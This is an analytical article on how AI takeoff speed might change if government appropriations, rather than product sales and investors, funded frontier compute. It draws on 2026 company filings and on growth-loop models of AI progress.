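# How AI takeoff changes when government budgets, not product revenue, pay for computing power

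## What an AI takeoff is and who could pay for it

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. Most research on the subject tries to estimate its speed, which depends partly on how quickly developers can add computing power. Large technology firms now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on computing power, and that money comes from customers and investors. In November 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a crash programme that the federal government would fund instead. A few months earlier, a widely read essay had predicted that some such project would exist by 2027 or 2028.

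### Measuring a takeoff

There are two common ways to measure a takeoff, and they can give different answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, traces one to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the other to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Bostrom measured the time from human-level AI to superintelligent AI. He called a takeoff slow if it took decades to centuries, moderate if it took months to years, and fast if it took minutes to days. Christiano measured economic growth. In his slow takeoff, output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Even that growth would be extremely rapid by historical standards.

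The two measures give different results if AI improves inside a laboratory and few people outside can use it. By Bostrom's measure, a takeoff is then under way, even though the economy looks much as it did before. A government project that kept its models to itself would fit that description, so Bostrom's measure is more useful when the subject is funding.

Estimates of takeoff speed vary widely. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures the time from an "Automated Coder", an AI that fully automates software engineering, to an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group estimates that this would take 1.5 years if developers go at full speed, according to Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Sarma and colleagues describe others who expect a decade or more between AI that can do all research and development and superintelligent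 AI. They think better algorithms will get harder to find, or that hardware and data will hold progress back.

### Compute and why its growth matters

Compute is the usual shorthand for computing power, meaning specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. People measure it in chips, dollars or arithmetic operations (FLOP).

A developer uses some of its compute to serve paying customers (serving compute) and the rest for research (research compute). Research compute runs experiments that test ideas for better models, as well as training, the long computation that produces a new model and can take three months or more. Increasingly, it also runs AI systems that do AI research themselves. Chips used to serve customers aren't available for research, so serving more customers leaves less compute for research. Gan, an economist who models a developer during takeoff, assumes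 that half of compute goes to making models more capable, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. These shares are scenario assumptions, not figures from company accounts.

More research compute allows more experiments and bigger training runs and, once AI systems can do the research, more researchers. The frontier companies employ thousands of human researchers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that a single frontier developer's present compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, assuming AI systems reach expert level at research and cost about as much to run as today's.

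Gan's model shows how much the growth of compute can contribute. Its central equation is

dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε

Here F is the capability of the best model, K is the developer's total compute, and x is the share of that compute that goes to capability research. φ(F) is how much progress a given amount of compute yields when a model of capability F helps with the research. The exponent ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in research speed when research compute rises by one percent. If ε is one half, quadrupling research compute doubles research speed.

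In the scenario, compute doubles every six months, so it grows eightfold over an 18-month takeoff. At an elasticity of one half, that growth alone makes research about 2.8 times as fast by the end. Better AI researchers, the φ term, contribute another factor of ten. If compute stays flat and everything else in the equation is unchanged, the takeoff lasts about 32 months instead of 18.

That figure's accuracy depends on its inputs, which are judgments. With an elasticity near zero, flat compute would make almost no difference. But the figure shows why most estimates of takeoff speed need a forecast of compute growth, even if the forecaster hasn't considered who buys the chips. Gan assumes compute grows at a fixed rate set outside the model.

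Some researchers think that AI progress could speed up sharply even without more chips. In the software loop, better AI finds better algorithms, which make better AI, with compute held fixed. Chan and colleagues note that this loop is fast because a developer can use an improved model for research almost immediately, while new hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. They say the evidence is mixed on whether limited compute would hold the loop back. The limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion of progress if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow. Nobody yet knows whether they do. If they don't, who pays for new chips matters much less during a takeoff.

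In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) defines a feedback loop's generation time as the time it takes to go around once. He proves that growth cannot approach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time falls rapidly towards zero. That is conceivable for software, but it is hard to see how it could happen in a loop where a company or government has to raise money, order chips and put up a building each time.

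### Sales and appropriations

Developers and their backers now pay for compute with sales revenue and investors' capital. Sarma and colleagues use 2025 figures to put AI infrastructure spending by Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta at more than $300 billion a year. Chan and colleagues note that frontier AI companies are spending more, relative to the US economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

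Investors put in money because they expect sales later, so both kinds of private money depend on people and businesses adopting the models. This creates the revenue loop, in which better AI brings more sales and investment, which buy more compute, which makes better AI. Expected sales don't fully determine spending, though. Sarma and colleagues observe that firms may also spend out of fear that a competitor will get to transformative AI first, whatever they believe about their own prospects.

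The alternative is an appropriation, a law that lets a government body commit public money to a stated purpose. In the United States, Congress passes these laws. A project funded this way needs legislators' votes rather than customers, and legislators may vote for it because they fear China or want a data centre in their state. Better AI could well persuade them to spend more, but not necessarily at the rate at which it attracts customers.

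### Four separate questions

People who talk about an "AI Manhattan Project" often mean several things at once. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, lists three features: the US government starts the project, it pools private AI resources such as compute, and spending reaches the share of national income that the Manhattan Project or Apollo took at its peak. But to work out the effect of funding, it helps to ask separately who owns the project, who pays for it, whether it absorbs its rivals and whether it releases its models.

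An AI company's ownership can change without changing how it funds itself or whom it competes with. In June 2026, President Trump told reporters that the public might become a partner in AI companies, an idea similar to one from Senator Bernie Sanders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). If the Treasury took a tenth of a company's shares, the company could still sell subscriptions, buy chips with the proceeds and compete with the same rivals.

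A government can pay for an AI developer's computing power without owning the company. Private shareholders own Lockheed Martin, for example, while the Defense Department pays for its fighter jets, and an AI developer could work under contract in the same way. Governments can also support AI companies through means other than funding their compute. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’*, reported a Trump administration plan to name more than two dozen national champions and help them sell abroad. These companies would still depend on revenue from customers.

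Merging rival developers would be a further step. It would create a consolidated project, meaning one organisation that holds most of a country's or alliance's frontier AI compute and staff. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that a government can be deeply involved with several developers through contracts and partnerships, without merging them. Consolidation could also happen without public money, if training became so expensive that the market supported very few developers, although antitrust law pushes against a monopoly. A merger would have to be broad to gather most of the chips, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together held only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

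Merging AI projects and spending more on chips both give the leading project more compute. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five and bring the growth of training runs forward by about a year, without Congress buying any extra chips. This gain happens only once because it comes from pooling existing chips. A takeoff that lasts years also depends on how many new chips arrive each year.

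Public release means making a model available to customers or the public instead of using it only inside the project. A consolidated, government-funded project could still do this. Forethought suggests that many companies might adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them. It adds that the project would be releasing models as a matter of policy rather than to survive competition, so it could more easily reverse that decision. Private developers already use new systems internally before releasing them.

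The answers partly depend on one another. A developer that permanently withholds its models has no sales revenue, and investors will not wait forever for a return, so it needs another payer. But a government can pay for a project and still let it sell its products.

### Where the idea comes from

People were comparing AI projects to the Manhattan Project, the US programme that built the first atomic bombs, before anyone in Washington took up the idea. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) used the name for a proposed safety effort. The version about a race to build the most capable AI owes most to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a hedge fund. Aschenbrenner published a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*, online in June 2024. According to Fortune (2025), the essay made Aschenbrenner known well beyond AI safety circles,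 seemingly overnight.

One chapter, *IV. The Project*, forecasts that some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, would be under way by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are Aschenbrenner's), and "Congress will appropriate trillions for chips and power". Aschenbrenner expected something more like a joint venture, or the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing, than literal nationalisation. Private companies could pursue civilian uses after the initial danger had passed.

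Aschenbrenner relies on the precedent of spring 2020, when Congress went from near-indifference to Covid to appropriating more than a tenth of GDP within weeks. The chapter also describes a less encouraging precedent, the atomic bomb. After Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research funding, and the full-scale bomb programme did not begin until December 1941.

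Aschenbrenner argues for a government project because of espionage, the need for a proper chain of command, safety, and rivalry with China, not because private capital is short. He forecasts that private companies will build clusters costing over $100 billion before the government steps in. In his scenario, the government appropriates money for AI because it has decided to treat AI as a matter of national defence. In the chapter, he does not work out how public funding would then affect the pace of investment.

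On 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission officially recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to report on the security side of trade with China. The recommendation was the first of 32 in the Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all twelve members voted for. The Commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

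The Commission recommended that Congress give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts, with funding to match, with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also recommended that the secretary of defense give AI-related items a "DX rating", which puts orders for them at the front of suppliers' queues. The government would pay for the programme, but the Commission named no sum, did not ask for a merger and did not say whether the public would get to use the results.

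### The position in December 2026

So far, the recommendation has not been followed and the forecast has not come true. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a check of the essay's predictions as of 21 May 2026, found that most of the technical and infrastructure forecasts it examined had come true or were on course. Most of the political forecasts showed little sign of coming true. Laboratories had not merged, and Congress had not provided trillions of dollars. Some of these forecasts have deadlines in 2027–28 or later, so it is too early to call them wrong.

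Since then Congress has focused more on controlling private developers than on replacing their investors. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious bills on frontier AI as of early December. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require government approval before a model's release, but customers would still pay for the models. The Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's programme to apply AI to science, is publicly funded, but it does not fund the frontier developers' growth, which private money still pays for. The Manhattan Project comparison also has critics. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

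So nobody has observed a takeoff funded by government budgets. Sarma and colleagues report an older, underlying disagreement in which people who expect a gradual takeoff generally think that capability and adoption will move together, while people who expect a rapid one think that the two could separate. Money is one of the things that currently link them, because a company that wants more chips has to get its models used or convince investors that they will be. When a government appropriates the money, legislators' judgment replaces that requirement, which could mean more compute or less. If the link from adoption to compute is cut, what happens to the growth of compute and to a takeoff that depends on it?

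## How sales and investors pay for compute today

The accounts of two companies show the link from adoption to compute. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published detailed figures when it listed its shares in autumn 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is still private, but journalists have obtained its forecasts. Anthropic's customers now cover nearly all of its running costs, while investors cover more than half of OpenAI's spending.

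### One turn of the revenue loop

In the revenue loop, a better AI model attracts more usage and brings in more revenue, which raises investors' expectations and leads to compute contracts for the next model. Some economic models of AI progress include such a loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), for example, models higher output as financing more compute and data.

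The early steps can be very quick. Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) reports that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. Revenue therefore rises almost as soon as usage does. In the first quarter of 2026, the company's annualised revenue (current sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) links that increase to demand for coding tools and AI agents. It is hard to tell how much of it came from better models and how much from customers finding new uses for the ones they had.

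Investors can provide money almost as fast. Anthropic raised $65 billion in late May, about two months after that quarter ended. It filed for its stock market listing on 26 October and received the money before the end of November, though it had been preparing the filing for some time.

Compute takes longer to arrive, and the wait varies widely between contracts. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the dates for Anthropic's three largest cloud suppliers. Anthropic signed with Google in March 2026 for a term that began in April, and with Amazon in April for a term that began in May. It signed with Microsoft in November 2025 for a term that began a year later. Once a term begins, the supplier delivers capacity in blocks, which can be late. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chips it rents from other firms were behind schedule.

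Chips also take time to install. Epoch AI assumes that one or two quarters pass between a chip's sale and its first use. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and had cut this to weeks by the end of that year. Training the new model then takes another three months or more.

If these steps happen in sequence, one turn of the loop takes roughly one to two years when suppliers have to build the capacity, and perhaps less than a year when the chips are already running. A developer can pay to shorten it. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half of its compute bill, on short-term commitments. The company said this compute cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

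### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments*, 2026). Anthropic therefore had about $1.82 of revenue for each dollar of compute and infrastructure expense.

That average covers a period of rapid change. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic took in about 70 cents for each dollar of compute, according to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). The ratio tripled within two quarters and then fell back. The first-quarter figures in the table are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

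| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure cost | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

Developers also pay for staff, offices and other expenses. Anthropic's total operating costs in the first half were about $17.0 billion. Revenue covered 96 percent of that, leaving an operating loss of $693 million. In cash terms, customers covered all of its spending. The business generated $3.93 billion of cash and spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment, which left a surplus of about $3.45 billion. The two measures differ partly because the operating loss includes pay in shares, which uses no cash. The third quarter looks similar, with revenue at 97 percent of operating costs.

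Headlines reported a much worse number, a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year. As Nolan explains in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026), $72.4 billion of that loss was an accounting charge, not spending on chips. Anthropic recorded the charge because notes that investors could convert into shares had become more valuable.

Anthropic raised $65 billion from investors in May, four times as much as customers paid it in the whole half-year. Customers' payments were enough to cover the money going out, and the surplus went into reserves. By the end of September, Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, and its November listing added more than $100 billion. It needs reserves this large because it has promised to buy far more compute than it uses now.

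Some of Anthropic's investors also supply its compute. Anthropic said its May funding round included $15 billion from large cloud companies, $5 billion of it from Amazon. Amazon sells Anthropic compute, so part of its investment can come back as payment for cloud services. Cloud companies can raise money against their older businesses, which gives Anthropic access to compute that its own sales could not yet pay for.

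### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in during 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that this is about 80 percent above the company's earlier forecast. Revenue should be about $35 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (2026).

Together these imply cash spending of around $80 billion. Customers supply about 44 percent of it, and the rest comes from investors, lenders and money that OpenAI raised earlier. The split is approximate because a company does not always receive cash in the same period that it records the sale. But the share was similar in the third quarter, when OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, so revenue covered 43 percent of its operating costs.

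Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. If so, OpenAI earns about 70 cents for each dollar it spends on compute, almost exactly what Anthropic earned at the end of 2025. The true ratio may be lower, because Brockman testified before OpenAI's spending accelerated in the second half of the year.

OpenAI expects its revenue to triple to about $105 billion in 2027, and expects to burn another $40 billion in cash. Customers would then cover 72 percent of its spending. Anthropic's recent history shows that customers' share of a company's spending can rise even faster than that, though very few companies have grown as fast as Anthropic.

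In a July presentation, OpenAI projected spending about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure over the five years through 2030 and burning $278 billion of cash (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Even if all of that cash went to compute, it would pay for only a third of the total. OpenAI is counting on sales for much of the rest, including projected revenue of $350 billion in 2030 alone, and on partners who finance data centres themselves. The $278 billion may already be too low, given how far 2026 has overshot projections.

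### Contracts that run to 2045

A cloud company that builds a data centre for one customer needs to know that the customer will pay. So developers sign contracts with minimum payments, which they owe even if they use less compute than the payments cover. Anthropic has promised at least $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by June 2033.

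Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver, and it can leave the Amazon contract if Amazon commits a serious breach and does not fix it. These terms protect Anthropic if a data centre is late, but not if its own customers leave.

Those customers have committed to very little future spending, and many can reduce their usage or end their contracts with limited notice or none. In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue yet to be earned, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts its compute payments due in the twelve months from the end of September at $70.7 billion. The company has been offering discounts to customers who commit to fixed minimum spending over several years, which would narrow the gap.

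Published totals for Anthropic's commitments differ by hundreds of billions of dollars because they include different items and because of new contracts in October. All of them are based on Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document companies must file before selling shares to the US public, and its amendments. For example, Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) includes capacity that will start in 2028 at the earliest, while other totals add leases of chips and equipment.

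| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Purchases of cloud compute from the main suppliers | Kahn |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of deals that start in 2026 or 2027, plus $125–150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031 | Forlini |
| $630 billion | Seven contracts for cloud services and equipment leases, of which 70 percent by value ($441 billion) are non-cancellable | Tully |
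| Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases plus leases of chips | Kahn |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after 30 September, in the amendment of 2 November | Rijo |
| $900.9 billion | Purchase and lease obligations in the amendment of 10 November | EconoTimes |

The last figure is the most recent and the broadest, but Sean notes that Anthropic's table of obligations leaves out the extra Google capacity for 2028 to 2031, which would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

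These totals are all spread over many years. Of the $900.9 billion, Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. It can comfortably afford the first year's payments. After that, payments average about $117 billion a year through 2030, while third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year, so Anthropic has promised to pay for compute with revenue it doesn't yet have.

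### Does compute follow revenue?

AI developers commit to much of their spending on compute before they have made the sales to cover it. Anthropic signed its Microsoft contract, which now carries the $44.9 billion minimum, in November 2025. Its revenue in the quarter that had just ended was $1.38 billion. OpenAI's compute bill for 2026 is larger than its revenue for the year.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company has to arrange compute years before it knows how much revenue that compute will produce. If it arranges too little, customers go to competitors, but if it arranges too much, it may be unable to pay. Amodei said the company therefore plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible.

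Spending on compute therefore depends on forecast revenue. Customers still affect that spending, because investors revise the forecast when sales disappoint. This may be the main reason investors have treated the two companies so differently this autumn. But relying on forecasts means private capital can already pay for compute well ahead of adoption.

Part of Anthropic's spending on compute does follow sales. When a company pays a premium for compute at short notice, its long-term contracts probably don't cover its current needs. In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose 47 percent and its compute cost rose 77 percent.

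### Where the loop breaks

Slow adoption is the most obvious threat, although demand appeared strong earlier in 2026. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) estimated that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models process and produce, was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Epoch AI reported in May that chip rental prices had risen by about 30 percent that year. By early December, however, The Information was reporting unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. That could be a pause between generations of chips or the first sign that supply has caught up with demand.

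If adoption stalled, Anthropic could use its revenue, reserves and the proceeds of its listing to keep paying for the compute it has ordered until 2029 or 2030. This is a rough estimate, which assumes that revenue stays at the third-quarter level, costs other than compute stay flat and the company raises no more money. Anthropic would cut back on new contracts much sooner, so the main effect of a stall in 2027 would be fewer chips around the end of the decade.

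A loss of confidence among investors affects a company faster if it depends on them. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (The Next Web, 2026). *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction.

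Anthropic sold its shares anyway about two weeks later, raising its $100 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. By early December the market valued the company at $1.4 trillion. OpenAI cut back a funding round to $20 billion and still had to give investors more time to decide. At the 2026 rate of cash burn, $20 billion would last a little over five months. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to go public at a valuation below the $1.25 trillion it wants in the current round.

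The contrast between the two companies fits the idea that revenue matters more when money is scarce, though two companies are a small sample and investors have other reasons to prefer one over the other. In a boom, investors will pay for compute based on a forecast. When they become nervous, a company whose customers already cover its costs can carry on, while one that still needs investors' money has to bargain with them for it.

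OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to use debt, the usual alternative to selling shares. OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes its borrowing expensive. Anthropic's suppliers could provide financing, with $42 billion from the chip company Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Anthropic will need more capital than before because it has begun to lease equipment for its own data centres, at a cost of $125.2 billion over five years before interest.

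The suppliers are under financial strain as well. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, the five companies together would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building at the same pace. Higher interest rates could therefore slow the growth of compute even if every AI developer met its sales targets.

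### How fast the chip stock grows

The world's stock of AI chips, measured by computing power, has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI data from January 2026. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that compute capacity grew more slowly over the latest year, by 2.6 times. Capacity to run AI agents grew faster, by 4.6 times, because that work also depends on memory and on the connections between chips.

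Total computing power is growing more slowly because growth in new chip sales has slowed. The computing power of chips sold per quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chip. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5 times a year, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total will settle at about the same rate. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant.

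Leading developers have expanded their computing power faster than the world as a whole. OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, the same pace that Gan assumes for a takeoff, partly because it took a larger share of the chips that others were already buying. Epoch AI illustrates how long that can last. If OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple it each year while the world total triples, they will hold about 80 percent within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as chip production. A developer can use revenue to outbid other buyers for existing capacity, but getting the industry to produce more takes more time and far more money.

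Most of the growth in the industry's computing power has come from higher spending. Capital spending by the large cloud companies has risen about 70 percent a year, and each dollar has bought about 30 percent more computing power than the year before. Together, these increases multiply the total computing power of new chips by about 2.2 each year, close to You's measurement. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about two thirds of that growth and better chips for the rest.

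As a rough estimate, if spending on chips stayed at its present level for a year, the stock of computing power would still grow by about 80 percent, compared with 160 percent in the latest year, because buyers would add another year's worth of somewhat better chips and keep the old ones. In a second flat year, it would grow by a little under 60 percent. Spending is now close to $1 trillion a year, so any replacement for today's investors would have to provide that much just to sustain these lower rates.

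## What the growth equations say when the revenue loop is removed

Private spending on compute rises as AI improves, because customers and investors respond to better models. A government that matched only one year of that spending would therefore not fully replace it, and a government budget might respond less to AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues represent the strength of this response with a single number in their model of AI progress. Changing that number gives a rough idea of how a takeoff depends on the response.

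### The loops and how they combine

The central quantity in the model is algorithmic efficiency. If better algorithms let a developer train an equally capable AI with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Human and AI researchers improve the algorithms, which combine with training compute and data to make AI more capable. More capable AI raises economic output, which pays for more compute and data.

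Each of these links has an elasticity. The letters below stand in for the paper's longer notation.

| Letter | What responds | What rises by 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| q | Rate of algorithmic discovery | AI capability |
| h | Rate of algorithmic discovery | Algorithmic efficiency already achieved |
| e | Rate of algorithmic discovery | Compute for experiments |
| r | Rate of algorithmic discovery | Compute that runs AI researchers |
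| a | AI capability | Algorithmic efficiency |
| t | AI capability | Training compute |
| d | AI capability | Training data |
| y | Output | AI capability |

The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in algorithms makes AI 2 percent more capable, and a 1 percent increase in capability speeds up discovery by 0.2 percent. Then a 1 percent improvement in algorithms speeds up discovery by 0.4 percent.

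Self-sustaining acceleration is progress that speeds up without growth in outside inputs, such as the number of human researchers. In the model, it happens when

qa/(1 − h) + y(t + d) + ya(e + r)/(1 − h) > 1

With compute held fixed, the software loop is qa/(1 − h). In the training loop, y(t + d), better AI brings in money that buys training compute and data for the next model. In the experiment loop, ya(e + r)/(1 − h), the money buys compute for experiments and AI researchers, which lead to better algorithms. The training and experiment loops together make up the revenue loop.

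Dividing by 1 − h accounts for the effect of past discoveries on new ones. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, h is well below one, so steady progress has required more and more research. If the whole sum is below one, growth slows unless some outside input keeps growing. If it is exactly one, growth is exponential.

Output can mean GDP or the revenue of a single AI company. The company version fits questions about funding better, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that company-level loops already operate. They assume that spending on compute and data rises in proportion to revenue, and that a company can buy more chips without raising their price much. The second assumption is less likely to hold for a project that buys most of a country's chips, because some of the extra money would go toward higher prices.

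Both the training loop and the experiment loop contain y. If better AI brought in no extra money, y would be zero, so both loops would vanish and only the software loop would remain.

### How strong the software loop is

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the software loop from rough figures. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which implies that the long-run return to research is about one. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Tripling training compute adds about seven points, and they assume that tripling algorithmic efficiency does the same. With these figures, the strength of the software loop reaches one if each extra point makes research 15 percent more productive.

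Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. That is about 9 percent per point, which puts the software loop at 0.6. A loop of 1 would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

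Cunningham and colleagues think that even fourfold is very likely too high. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which evaluates frontier AI models, used the growth in code output at Anthropic to estimate the gain. Assuming that the code is as good and as concise as before, Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree. A gain of exactly twofold would put the software loop at about 0.3.

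The return to research is just as uncertain. Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, counting every stage of development. At that rate, the same 9 percent per point would put the software loop at about 1.2, already above the threshold. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower than these calculations assume.

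More recent evidence suggests that the software loop is getting stronger. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 times if METR includes models from other companies. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to help from AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

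*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a reproduction number for AI progress, similar to the one epidemiologists use for a disease. It is the boost that better AI gives to later research, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the number is above one, a small gain in capability leads to larger gains in later development cycles. A developer with plenty of staff and compute can make rapid progress while the number is below one, so a doubling of speed does not prove that it has passed one. When the number is only just above one, the acceleration may be too slow to notice at first.

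0.6 is a reasonable figure for the period since coding agents appeared, but the software loop could now be above or below the threshold.

### Replacing the market's response with a budget response

Cunningham and colleagues point out that output in their equations can also stand for the money a developer has to spend, whether from sales or fundraising. In that case, y is the extra budget that an improvement in AI brings in. They do not apply the model to public money, but doing so requires only one substitution. For a consolidated project funded by appropriations, y becomes the budget response, meaning the elasticity of the appropriation with respect to AI capability.

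The budget response is easiest to measure relative to the market's. A value of 1 means that legislators increase spending as strongly as customers and investors would for the same improvement in AI, and a value of 0 means that the improvement does not affect government spending.

Suppose, for illustration, that the software loop is 0.6 and the training and experiment loops add up to 0.5 at the market's response. With private funding the total is 1.1, so the acceleration sustains itself. With a fixed budget the total is 0.6, and with a budget response of 0.5 it is 0.85. The budget response has to be 0.8 to reach the threshold, because 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.

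The answer changes a lot with the strength of the software loop. The table keeps the other loops at 0.5.

| Software loop | Total with a fixed budget | Total with a budget response of 0.5 | Total with private funding | Budget response needed to reach one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.15 | 1.40 | 0.2 |
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.45 | 1.70 | None |

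If the software loop's strength is only 0.3, private funding doesn't produce self-sustaining acceleration either. To produce it, legislators would have to respond more strongly than the market does. A weak response from legislators is enough if the loop's strength is 0.9.

Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated the condition with the money loops included, but recent growth rates give a rough idea of how strong those loops could be. Since 2010, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, together equivalent, for capability, to 12 to 15 times as much compute each year. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, with Anthropic's growing much faster. If better models caused all of that growth, 1 percent more training compute would bring in about 0.4 percent more revenue, so the training loop would be about 0.4, leaving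 data aside. The experiment loop would add about 0.3 if compute accounts for two thirds of research costs and salaries for the rest.

A total of 0.7 for the two loops is probably too high, because some revenue growth comes from customers finding new uses for models they already have. If better models cause about 70 percent of the revenue growth, the total falls to the 0.5 in the example.

If AI kept improving at its recent pace, legislators with a budget response of 0.8 would have to raise the appropriation by about 85 percent every year, somewhat faster than large cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending. A budget response of 0.5 would mean increases of a little under 50 percent a year.

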